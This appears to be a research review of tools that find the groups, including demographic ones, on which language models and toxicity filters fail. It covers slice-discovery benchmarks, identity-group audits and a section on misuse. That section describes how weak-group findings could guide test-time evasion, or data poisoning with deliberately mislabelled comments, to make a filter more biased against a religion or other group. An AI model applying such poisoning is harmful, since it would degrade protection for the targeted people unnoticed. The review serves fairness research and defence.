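# Finding the groups a language model fails: error-analysis tools, demographic disparities and the risk of misuse

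## Error analysis by group, and why its results could help an attacker

Error analysis is the study of which inputs a machine-learning model gets wrong and what those inputs have in common. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to classify it or write more of it. Researchers who analyse their errors often find that a model that does well overall does much worse on some recognisable kind of text, such as one dialect, or sentences that mention one religion. Some of these kinds of text are associated with particular groups of people, and then the weakness can amount to discrimination. Developers need to know about the weakness to repair it, but the same knowledge could help someone who wants the model to treat those people worse. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) raises this concern about the error-analysis tool it introduces.

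### How a 95% average can contain a 70% group

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 online comments as toxic or harmless and gets 9,500 right, an accuracy of 95%. Of the 10,000 comments, 500 mention a particular religion, and the model gets only 350 of those right, or 70%. This group makes up 5% of the data but accounts for 150 of the model's 500 errors, or 30%. On the other 9,500 comments, the model is 96.3% accurate.

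Overall accuracy changes little even when the group's accuracy changes a lot. If a developer raised the group's accuracy from 70% to the 96.3% that everyone else gets, overall accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.3%. If the group's accuracy fell to 50%, overall accuracy would drop to 94%, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs.

In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) examined a model that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was 90% on reviews of clubs and 85% on reviews of movie theaters. It was lowest, at 72%, on reviews of waterfront businesses, but the test data included only 11 of those, and one more correct answer would have raised the score to 82%. None of these groups is obviously related to demographics. Finding a group on which a model is less accurate doesn't by itself show that the errors affect anyone's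 rights.

### Groups, error slices and disparities

A *group*, here, is any set of inputs that share a feature, such as a topic. A *demographic group* is one that a characteristic of people defines, whether those people write the text or appear in it. An *error slice* is a coherent group on which a model makes clearly more errors than it does overall. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give the condition as a formula:

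$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \varepsilon$$

X is an input, Y is the right answer, and f is the model. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse, S = 1 marks the inputs that belong to the slice, and ε is a margin the analyst picks. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. With this loss, the comments about religion have an error rate of 0.30, compared with 0.05 overall, so they qualify for any margin below 0.25.

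The definition requires a group to be coherent. Otherwise, an analyst could call all 500 of the model's errors a group and report a true but useless error rate of 100%.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) compares a model's loss on a group with its loss on the rest of the data, instead of on the whole dataset. This choice of baseline matters mainly for large groups, because they strongly affect the overall average. In the paper's example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.35 overall. The loss for men is 0.19 higher than for women but only 0.06 higher than the overall figure, which men raise because they make up two thirds of the data.

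A *disparity* is a difference between groups in a stated measure. The measure needs stating because a different one can change which group is worse off. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented loan model with 16 applicants. The model is right about all seven women but only 67% of the nine men, so it does worse for men on accuracy. However, the rejected women would have needed an average of 45.2 more units of income to be approved, compared with 24.9 for the rejected men, so women are worse off on that measure.

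### Two kinds of error, two kinds of harm

A toxicity filter scores comments so that a website can hide the abusive ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a filter because it counts all errors alike. When the filter flags a harmless comment, which is called a *false positive*, the person who wrote it loses a chance to speak. A *false negative* is an abusive comment that gets through, leaving the people it attacks with less protection.

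Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial filters during 2024. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, has equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, many of them machine-written, and the hate in it is mostly implicit. On this data, Google's text service was 62.7% accurate and Perspective, a filter from a sister company, was 61.6% accurate, but the mix of errors was very different. Google wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

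Part of that gap probably comes from where the threshold was set. A filter gives each comment a score, and someone chooses the score above which comments are removed. Lowering that threshold lets less abuse through but removes more harmless comments. Hartmann and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, which is roughly the chance that a random hateful statement scores higher than a random harmless one. Perspective reached 82.9% and Google 65.0%. Perspective was therefore much better at distinguishing hateful from harmless statements than its accuracy suggests, and a lower threshold would have shifted some of the harm from its errors away from the targets of abuse and onto people whose harmless comments were removed.

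Filters can make opposite errors about the same group. Hartmann and colleagues found that the filters missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people and also flagged harmless content about them.

### People who write a text and people it is about

Those two harms can affect different people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the subject of a text from its reader and its author. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) makes the same distinction for gender, between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker.

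A filter's errors can harm the people who write comments or the people the comments are about. Flagging too many comments in African American English harms those who write that way, while missing coded insults about Jews harms Jews, whoever wrote the comments. Sometimes the writer and the subject are the same person, as in a comment that begins "as a gay man, I". Analysts can easily confuse the two groups when they read results. A set of comments that mention Muslims includes some by Muslims and some by people who loathe them, so the error rate on that set is not the error rate that Muslim users experience.

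Most of the evidence concerns subjects, the people a text is about. Rauh and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks for harmful output and counted the subject as a recipient of harm in all but three. One likely reason is that text is seldom labelled with its author. Pronouns reveal the gender of people in the text but nothing about its reader. Even subjects can be hard to identify. A list of identity terms misses "international bankers" as an antisemitic code phrase and wrongly flags "redskin" in a sentence about potatoes.

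### Checking known groups and discovering unknown ones

In *disaggregated evaluation*, the older way to look for weak groups, the developer names the groups in advance, marks which inputs belong to each, and reports performance for each group separately. This is simple when the data is a table with columns for sex and age, but text has no such columns, so someone has to add the labels. The method also finds only the weak groups someone thought to check, and Chung and colleagues point out that practitioners often cannot name every important one in advance, even after long study of the data.

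*Slice discovery* is the attempt to find error slices automatically, without a list of groups to check. Many tools turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then look for clusters where the model does badly. A person or another language model then reads each cluster and names it. Rajani and colleagues, for example, cluster only the worst 2% or so of a model's results and ask GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, what the texts in each cluster have in common.

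Searching this way produces false alarms. Chung and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 5% chance of flagging a group with nothing wrong with it, eight tests have a 34% chance of flagging at least one, and a real search may run through thousands of candidates. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work on a subtler problem, misleading slices. A tool may return a cluster of misclassified dentist reviews even though the model does well on dentist reviews in general, because the cluster contains only the ones it got wrong. The paper says analysts should treat the groups a tool finds as hypotheses, then gather every example of the named group and test the hypothesis on those. Rajani and colleagues did a version of this when they computed the Yelp scores above from all the reviews that matched each group's name.

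The first step, deciding which attributes to slice by, is unsettled for models that write text instead of choosing a label. Godfrey and colleagues gave this as one reason when they listed slicing large language models as an open problem in 2025.

### The worry, as its authors stated it

The discovery tool built by He and colleagues also helps people produce extra training sentences for the weak groups it finds. In a one-paragraph ethics section, they write that these groups may be related to marginalised demographic groups that are underrepresented in the data. Finding them can expose discriminatory behaviour and help reduce it, because developers can then add the missing data. But malicious actors may use the same information to "create adversarial examples that further bias the model". To counter this, He and colleagues suggest "involving the user audience or implementing fairness regulations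 in the interactive procedure". They add that the tool cannot help groups that are missing from the large language model that writes the new sentences.

The paragraph proposes two safeguards, joined by an "or", but doesn't specify the user audience, what a fairness regulation would require, or who would enforce it. The "interactive procedure" is presumably the stage where people review sentences from GPT-3 and correct their labels. If so, both safeguards apply only to people using the tool, and neither would affect someone who reads a list of weak groups and uses it elsewhere. The paragraph doesn't mention withholding results or warning a model's developer before publication, and elsewhere in the paper the authors say they will release their code and data.

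The worry was also hypothetical. He and colleagues describe in detail four groups of examples that models handle poorly, including film reviews with mixed feelings and pairs of sentences that differ in formality. None of these groups is demographic, and the paper reports no attack.

Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* raises a broader version of the same fear. It describes hypothetical cases in which hate groups use deliberately biased algorithms to exclude people, and companies release biased data as bait for their competitors. Neither case requires an error-analysis tool, but He and colleagues suggest that knowing a model's existing weaknesses would make this kind of misuse easier.

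### Two meanings of "adversarial examples"

The phrase in the ethics section is ambiguous, and the two readings lead to quite different threats.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "adversarial example" in its taxonomy of attacks for an input that someone has altered to make a trained model err. This is a *test-time attack*. For example, a troll who learns that a filter misses coded insults about disabled people can post such insults without being blocked. The insults do harm, but they don't change the filter. In this sense of the term, an adversarial example can't "further bias the model" because it only exploits a bias the model already has.

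In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred polite comments about a religion to a filter's training set, each labelled "toxic". The next version of the filter may then treat the religion's name as a stronger sign of abuse, and it will do so for every user until a developer cleans the data and retrains it. *SAGE* (2026) contrasts poisoning, which can have long-lasting effects on a model's behaviour, with test-time attacks, which leave the model uncorrupted. He and colleagues most likely meant poisoning, since they wrote about changing the model.

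It may also explain why they thought of the danger. Their repair method adds correctly labeled sentences from a weak group to the training data, and a poisoner could add the same sentences with the wrong labels.

The two attacks are harder to distinguish when developers retrain a model on the inputs it receives in use. NIST gives the example of systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on data from the plant's sensors, so an attacker who can imitate faulty sensor readings can influence what the next version learns.

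### What has to hold for the worry to come true

A published finding that a model performs poorly on some group can help someone poison the model to make it more biased only if four conditions hold. A test-time attack requires less, since the attacker needs no access to training and does not alter the model.

1. **The attacker could not easily get the information elsewhere.** Anyone who can send text to a model and see its answers can look for weak groups. Hartmann and colleagues did so with no view of the filters' internals, and two of the five services were free. Their audit took more than five million queries, but it covered eight demographic groups and four datasets, and an attacker with one target in mind would need far fewer. Someone who hates a particular group also doesn't need a tool to choose the target. If this condition fails, the attack may still happen, but the publication made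 little difference to it.

2. **The attacker can get data into training.** A hired labeller can. A stranger to a company that trains only on its own records mostly cannot. Data from the open web lies somewhere in between: *SAGE* cites work showing that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that it pointed to. That is a tiny share, and also about 40,000 images. Control over the examples need not include control over their labels, though, and without it the attacker has to use subtler methods than mislabelling.

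3. **Knowing that the group is weak is a help.** This is the least obvious of the four. Weakness is a high error rate today, while *susceptibility* is how easily poisoning can damage performance on a group, and the two could come apart. Perhaps a few bad examples are enough to tip a model that is already unsure about a group. Or perhaps a group with 150 of its 500 comments already wrong has less left to spoil. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that susceptibility varies widely with the dataset and the group, and that even closely related groups in census data can differ a good deal. An error rate may therefore be a poor guide for an attacker. The tool that He and colleagues built also estimates how far extra training data would change accuracy on a group, which might be a better one, though they measured this only for repair.

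4. **Nobody notices.** According to NIST, poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard performance figures. Poisoning that targets one small group may not, for the reason the comment example gives: a fall from 70% to 50% in the group costs one point overall. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) describes attacks of this kind on models that read medical images, where false labels for chosen demographic groups led to missed diagnoses that the paper calls undetectable. Whether a developer spots such a fall depends a great deal on whether the developer tracks that group separately, and to do that, somebody has to have identified the group first.

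## Benchmark tests of tools that find weak groups automatically

Slice discovery tools are meant to find groups that a model fails without anyone suspecting those groups beforehand. Their published success rates don't establish whether they can do this for demographic groups in text, because most tests used images, or groups such as film genres and news topics. Only a few looked at gender, race or religion in written comments.

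### The usual procedure

Most of the tools follow the same four steps.

1. **Run the model on labelled data.** Someone must already have recorded the right answer for every text. Developers use data the model didn't train on, because a large network fits its training data almost perfectly and, as Yu and colleagues note, its few mistakes there reveal little about how it will do elsewhere.
2. **Turn each text into a vector.** This list of numbers, called an *embedding*, can come from the internal layers of the model under test or from a separate model.
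3. **Cluster the texts by meaning and error.** Clustering by meaning alone produces topics, on many of which the model does fine. Clustering by error alone produces a heap of mistakes with nothing in common. The tools differ mainly in how they combine the two.
4. **Describe each cluster in words.** Some tools leave this to a person or a language model, and others test the cluster against a fixed list of features.

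The tests on identity groups use two public collections of online comments. Jigsaw, the company behind the Perspective filter, released one for a contest to build toxicity classifiers with less unintended bias. The other, CivilComments, has 244,436 comments in the version that Yu and colleagues used. In both, human raters marked whether each comment was toxic and, for many comments, which identities it mentioned. The identity labels describe the people a comment is about, not the person who wrote it. Both collections come from the archive of a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017, so agreement between results on them is weaker evidence than agreement between results on unrelated collections would be.

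### Domino's mixture model

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built the tool that most later ones use as their point of comparison. Domino treats the data as if a simple random process had produced it. The process first picks a slice. It then draws an embedding from a bell-shaped cloud around that slice's centre, a right answer from the slice's own odds, and a model prediction from another set of odds. Fitting the tool means finding the centres and odds that make the real data most likely, by maximising

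$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here z is an example's embedding, y is the right answer, ŷ is the model's prediction and S_j is the j-th slice. The algorithm alternates between estimating which slice each example belongs to and re-estimating the slices, until the fit stops improving.

The weight γ sets how much errors matter compared with meaning when Domino clusters examples. At γ = 0, Domino clusters by meaning alone. A larger γ makes it favor grouping examples with the same kind of error. If the right answer in a slice is "toxic" 95% of the time and the model predicts "harmless" 90% of the time, the slice consists mostly of abuse the model missed.

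Domino names a slice using an embedding model trained on paired images and text, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches the result. The subtraction keeps the tool from describing a slice of misclassified birds as "bird".

### What tests on known groups can prove

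Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases so that they would know in advance which groups a tool should find. Each case has a dataset, a model and at least one labelled slice on which the model does badly. They produced the weakness in three ways: making a subgroup rare, at 1% to 10% of its class; making an attribute correlate with the right answer, so that a model could come to rely on it; or giving a subgroup wrong labels.

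Domino found the known slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but no text.

Slices with correlated attributes are probably the closest match to demographic bias in a toxicity filter. If comments that name a religion are toxic more often than other comments in the training data, a classifier may treat the name as a sign of abuse. On slices of this type in the photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a crude baseline that groups examples only by correct label and prediction.

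Tests like these can show that a tool can recover a certain kind of group, and they allow a fair comparison between tools. They can't show how often a tool falsely reports a weakness in a model without one, because every test case contains one. They also cover only labelled attributes, so if a tool finds a real weak group that nobody labelled, the test counts it as a failure. To address this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues added simulated models whose errors outside the chosen slice are random. This makes the score easier to interpret, but the errors are no longer those of a real model.

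The 36% also means that Domino missed almost two thirds of the weak groups its makers knew about, so a developer who runs such a tool and finds nothing has little evidence that no weak groups exist. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give people a false sense of security. They also ask whether it might be less likely to identify underrepresented groups, but leave that question to future work.

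### Edisa's hit rates on gender, race and religion

Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, adapted the mixture model to text. Their tool, Edisa, replaces the right answer with an *error distance*, E = Y − Ŷ, where Y is the right answer written as zeros and a one and Ŷ is the model's probabilities. Suppose a comment is toxic, so that Y = (0, 1) for harmless and toxic. A classifier that gives it a 90% chance of being harmless has E = (−0.9, 0.9), and one that gives it 55% has E = (−0.55, 0.55). Both answers are wrong, but the error distance also records how wrong. Edisa then scores how well a text d fits slice S_j:

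$$L(d,S_j)=P(S_j)\,P(Z_d\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(E_d\mid S_j)^{\lambda_E}\,P(\hat Y_d\mid S_j)^{\lambda_Y}$$

In Edisa, all three quantities (embedding Z, error distance and prediction) follow bell-shaped distributions, and each has its own weight. Hua and colleagues say this makes Edisa easier to tune than Domino. Once fitted, Edisa can also flag likely errors among new, unlabelled texts by summing the score over every possible correct answer.

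Hua and colleagues tested Edisa on six general language datasets and three subsets of the Jigsaw comments, one each for gender, race and religion. They balanced each subset so that about half its comments carried a relevant identity label. They trained three classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text models from 2018 to 2020 that are tiny by current standards. Edisa then flagged test comments that it predicted a classifier would get wrong. The hit rate is the share of those comments that the classifier did get wrong.

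| Subset and classifier | Comments Edisa flagged | Edisa hit rate | Domino hit rate | Least confident comments | Random comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 1,160 | 65.4% | 70.1% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 1,334 | 65.4% | 57.7% | 52.6% | 45.0% |
| Gender, ELECTRA | 304 | 32.6% | 31.1% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Race, BERT | 1,049 | 73.6% | 66.7% | 48.6% | 39.6% |
| Race, RoBERTa | 1,254 | 72.8% | 62.4% | 47.6% | 41.6% |
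| Race, ELECTRA | 356 | 43.8% | 35.5% | 44.7% | 16.0% |
| Religion, BERT | 135 | 87.4% | 53.2% | n/a | 17.4% |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 142 | 43.7% | 48.8% | 43.7% | 14.4% |
| Religion, ELECTRA | 166 | 78.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

(The published figure for the empty cell is 48.62%, the same as for race. No whole number of hits out of 135 gives that percentage, so it is probably a copying error.)

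Edisa did badly with ELECTRA on gender and race, and with RoBERTa on religion. In those three cases, a developer would have done at least as well by picking the comments on which the classifier was least confident, without any clustering. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few mistakes for Edisa to learn from, which would mean that the tool works worst on the better models.

The last column of the table shows the error rate among randomly chosen comments, which estimates the classifier's overall, or background, error rate. BERT got about 43% of the gender comments wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so Edisa's 65% there is only 1.5 times the background rate. Its 33% for ELECTRA looks poor but is 2.6 times the background rate. The religion result for BERT is the most impressive, at five times the background rate, though it rests on 135 comments.

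Hua and colleagues also tried reversing the classifier's answer on every flagged comment. This raised BERT's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on gender and 11.7 on race, but lowered ELECTRA's by 4.2 and 1.0. When there are only two possible answers, reversing them lowers accuracy if fewer than half of the flagged ones are wrong, as was the case for ELECTRA.

A hit is an error the classifier made on a comment from a subset such as gender. The comment may not mention women. Hits also don't show whether the classifier did worse on comments about women than on comments about men, so none of these numbers measures a disparity.

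In the description step, Hua and colleagues check each error slice against 38 features they compiled, including race, religion, gender, age, nationality and sexual orientation. If a feature is significantly more common inside a slice than outside it, they treat it as a likely correlate of the errors. On the Jigsaw data, the test detected all the gender and religion features and three quarters of the race features in Edisa's slices. But a feature counted as detected if it was significant in any one slice. Testing many slices this way raises the risk of false alarms, which Chung and colleagues calculated for their own search.

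### Recovering planted identity features

Hua and colleagues also tested whether Edisa could recover known identity features, such as "Muslim" or "female". For each feature, they collected comments that had the feature and that the classifier got wrong. They planted these among an equal number of randomly chosen comments and counted how many of the planted comments ended up in error slices. *Recall* is the share of planted comments that the tool recovered, and *precision* is the share of recovered comments that were planted.

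Edisa had high recall (95% for gender, 88% for race and 96% for religion) but lower precision (52%, 29% and 28%, respectively). Domino's precision was within two points of Edisa's for all three.

Half of each test set was planted, so a tool that returned every comment would have 100% recall and 50% precision. Edisa's result on gender is barely better than that. The race and religion results don't fit the usual definition of precision. In a test set of 100 planted and 100 random comments, a tool that recovered 88 planted comments at 29% precision would have to return about 300 comments, more than the set contains. Hua and colleagues must have calculated precision in some other way, perhaps slice by slice, but they don't explain how. The figures can still be used to compare Edisa and Domino, which perform about equally, but they are poor evidence that either tool can isolate the comments about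 one race or religion.

### MCSD: high loss among close neighbours

Yu and colleagues objected that earlier tools never measure how coherent a slice is and just rely on clustering to produce coherence. Their method, MCSD, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, includes a measure of coherence in its objective.

MCSD first links every text to its nearest neighbours in embedding space. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the number of these links that stay inside it, divided by its size. If a slice has 50 comments and 400 internal links, its compactness is 8. MCSD then gives each text a weight w between 0 and 1 and solves

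$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i} w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

Here l_i is the model's loss on text i, and q_ij is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The analyst chooses λ, the weight of closeness relative to loss, and α, the largest share of the data the slice may contain. With λ = 0.2, a comment with a loss of 1.2 and ten links to the rest of the slice adds 3.2 to the total. An isolated comment with a loss of 2.5 adds 2.5, so MCSD selects the first comment over the second despite its lower loss. To find a second slice, the analyst removes the first slice from the data and runs the method again.

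On 886 image tests with known slices, MCSD beat Domino for all three types of weakness. When the cause was a correlated attribute, 47% of MCSD's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slice, compared with 36% of Domino's. For rare subgroups, the figures were 61% and 53%. MCSD also scored better on manifold compactness, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because MCSD directly maximises that quantity.

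In one image test, a model trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities correctly classified 76.4% of the blond people. MCSD found a slice on which the model was right only 33.8% of the time. The sampled faces in that slice were all male, although nobody had told the tool to check for sex. Researchers already knew about this weakness and often use the dataset because of it.

The result on text is more ambiguous. Yu and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on CivilComments and ran MCSD separately on the toxic and the harmless comments. The classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the MCSD slice, compared with 46.3% in the worst slice from any of the three rival tools. To find out what the comments in the MCSD slice had in common, they gave ChatGPT ten of them and ten from the toxic comments in general. ChatGPT described the slice as critical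 of conservatism, with "a defense of marginalized groups". The researchers read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities. They concluded that the classifier tends to label such comments harmless even when they are toxic.

If that is right, the filter's leniency doesn't obviously hurt the minorities in question. A comment can praise one group while insulting another, and a filter that lets it through fails to protect the group it insults. The description is also based on ten comments. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* recommends checking groups found this way by gathering every example that fits the description and measuring the model on all of them. Yu and colleagues did not do this for toxic comments that speak well of minorities. Until someone does, the 25.2% is known only for the comments MCSD selected, partly for their high loss, and can't be assumed for every comment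 that fits ChatGPT's description.

MCSD also found a slice of harmless comments on which accuracy fell from 90.9% to 60.8%. The errors there are false positives, but Yu and colleagues describe only the toxic slice.

### Asking a person to confirm membership

All these tools estimate which texts belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method in which a person judges a limited number of texts. The person first marks a few texts as inside or outside a suspected slice. A small classifier learns from these labels to predict membership, then selects another text for the person to judge. This repeats until the limit is reached. The most effective strategies selected the texts whose membership was most uncertain, since a label is less informative when the prediction is already confident.

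Zhang and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw comments, using the dataset's existing labels in place of a live person. They represented each comment with internal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They also tried features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts those vectors into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. With a few hundred labels, the membership classifier recognised identity slices such as "female" and "christian" with high accuracy. Slices defined by how readers had reacted to a comment, such as "disagree" and "sad", were much harder, and accuracy on some of them barely improved with up to 1,000 labels. The best accuracy for "disagree" was 85.8%, from 250 labels (about 2% of those available) and a neural network that needed careful tuning.

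Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. Comments about women or Christians tend to share words, unlike comments that readers disagree with. This suggests the method will have more trouble with coded references, which a list of identity terms also misses. Accuracy can also make the method look better than it is. If 10% of comments mention Christians, a program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate.

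The experiment measured whether the tool could recognise comments about women, not whether a toxicity classifier does worse on them. Zhang and colleagues took the slices from the dataset's labels without first checking that any was an error slice. They showed that once someone suspects a classifier does worse on comments about an identity group, picking out those comments takes little work.

### Putting a cluster into words

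Rajani and colleagues used GPT-3 to name clusters of texts in their tool, SEAL. When a cluster held more than about 25 texts, GPT-3 gave it a useless name, such as "customer reviews of products", so they split large clusters into pieces smaller than that. SEAL also found groups with names like "terrible food" whose reviews the dataset labelled positive. Many of these labels were wrong, and the model had classified the reviews correctly. A toxicity filter could likewise appear weak on comments about some group if raters mislabelled those comments and the classifier didn't copy their mistake.

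*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) checks its description of each weak group before using it. The tool clusters the texts and keeps the clusters where the classifier's error rate is above its average. A language model, the *explainer*, proposes what the texts in one cluster have in common. A second language model, the *evaluator*, judges whether the description fits each text inside and outside the cluster. The explainer receives the matches and mismatches and revises the description. This repeats until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or for at most five rounds. Menon and Srivastava used GPT-3.5 as the explainer and Mixtral, an open model, as the evaluator so that a model would not judge its own descriptions.

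Those thresholds still allow a loose description. Suppose a cluster has 20 texts out of 1,000, and the description fits 17 of them and 15% of the other 980. The description passes, but 147 of the 164 texts it fits are outside the cluster, and the classifier may handle those well. Menon and Srivastava found that the descriptions helped people recognise further members of a cluster and helped with retraining, but their data were questions sorted by type, news articles and tweets about COVID, and they didn't test demographic groups.

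### The 2026 tools and demographic groups

The tools described so far sort through a fixed set of texts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search for failures by writing new questions. Their tool, ProbeLLM, starts from existing benchmark questions and builds a tree in which each branch is a new question derived from an earlier one. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes the question and works out the right answer. The model under test then answers, and another language model marks the result. To decide which branch v of a question u to pursue, ProbeLLM gives each one a score:

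$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

The first term is the share of questions derived from v that the model got wrong. N is the number of times the search has expanded a question, so the second term is large for branches it has hardly tried. The constant β sets the balance between searching where failures are common and exploring new areas. ProbeLLM also alternates between writing questions on new topics and making small changes to existing ones.

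It then clusters the failures using both the question and a written account of what went wrong. A language model describes each cluster based on typical failures and pairs of very similar questions, where the tested model failed one and passed the other. The pairs help it determine where the weakness stops, which SEAL's labels don't show.

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, language and programming. Of the questions the tool generated from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 36% and Llama-3.1-8B 86%. Because the tool searches for questions that models fail, these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The tool found 10 clusters of failures for DeepSeek, compared with 4 from the existing benchmarks, and each test question cost less than ten cents.

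ProbeLLM's main experiments don't examine demographic groups. The tool accepts any starting questions, so an analyst could begin the search with questions about different religions. But it works only where an answer can be checked as right or wrong, and much bias appears in writing that has no correct version to compare it with, such as reference letters.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by cause instead of topic. For each wrong answer, a language model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It identifies the first serious mistake and gives it a short label. Further rounds merge the labels into broader categories. The researchers applied this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and got 17 categories, such as "computation error", "missing required element" and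 "inappropriate refusal".

None of the categories is demographic, and the method would tend to hide a demographic pattern. If a model refused reasonable questions about one religion more often than questions about others, all the refusals would fall into the same category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also avoided tasks where the model returns only a label, because such answers contain no reasoning to diagnose. This excludes most toxicity filters. The categories could still be useful if combined with group labels, to compare errors on questions about different groups of people. The researchers made a similar comparison between school subjects and found that factual errors made up an unexpectedly large share of mistakes on health questions, larger than on history questions.

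### Who could run these tools

How much access a tool needs determines whether outsiders can use it on a company's model.

| Tool | Right answers needed | Needed from the model under test | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Yes | Predictions | Separate embedding model |
| Edisa | Yes, to fit the tool | Confidence scores and, apparently, internal vectors | List of features for the descriptions |
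| SEAL | Yes | Loss on each text, internal vectors | Language model to name clusters |
| MCSD | Yes | Loss on each text | Separate embedding model |
| Active slice discovery | Yes | Internal vectors, in the published tests | Person to confirm membership |
| DISCERN | Yes | Predictions | Embedding model, two language models |
| ProbeLLM | The tool produces them | Written answers | Language model with search and code |
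| ErrorMap | Helpful | Written answers | Language model, ideally other models' correct answers |

SEAL and Edisa use a model's internal vectors, which only its developer can access unless the developer publishes the weights. Outsiders may still be able to find a closed model's weak groups by using embeddings from another model. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared such embeddings with the internal vectors of the classifier under test. On photographs, with real trained classifiers, the share of top-ranked examples that belonged to the known slice was almost 15 percentage points higher with the outside embeddings. The gap was much smaller for correlated attributes, probably because a model that relies on an attribute also represents it internally. If text behaves the same way, access to internal vectors gives developers little advantage in finding weak groups.

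Labelled data is the more serious requirement, and for toxicity much of it is already public. Someone with paid access to a commercial filter could run the CivilComments data through it, record the scores and apply Domino's method, DISCERN or MCSD to the results. The filter's maker could do the same, and its only major advantage would be its data. An outsider would first have to collect and label comments to study a group that the public labels don't cover, or one that people mostly attack in coded language.

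## Audits that compare language models across named demographic groups

Unlike slice discovery, an audit starts with groups that are already named, such as Black and White job applicants. Auditors mostly either score the model separately for each group on real texts (disaggregated evaluation) or run a *matched-pair* test, in which they write two inputs that differ only in a demographic cue, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity, and compare the model's answers.

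Real texts show how a model handles what people write. But one group's texts may be longer or harder than another's, so a gap in accuracy can have causes other than the group. Matched pairs rule out those causes because the two texts differ only in the cue that indicates the group, though the auditor usually has to invent the texts.

### Error rates for Black and White raters of sarcasm

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) examines whether a language model's judgements match some people's better than others'. In one of the datasets, people had rated short replies for sarcasm. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judge the replies behind 999 of these ratings, and counted an error whenever the model disagreed with the individual rater. The demographic groups are therefore groups of the replies'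 readers, not their writers or subjects.

The model disagreed with about 44 of the 117 ratings by Black people (38%) and about 209 of the 746 by White people (28%). The standard error of that 10-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38\times 0.62}{117}+\frac{0.28\times 0.72}{746}}\approx 0.048$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point to 19. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of ratings by Black people. With 746 ratings from each group, the margin of error would fall from about 9 points to 5.

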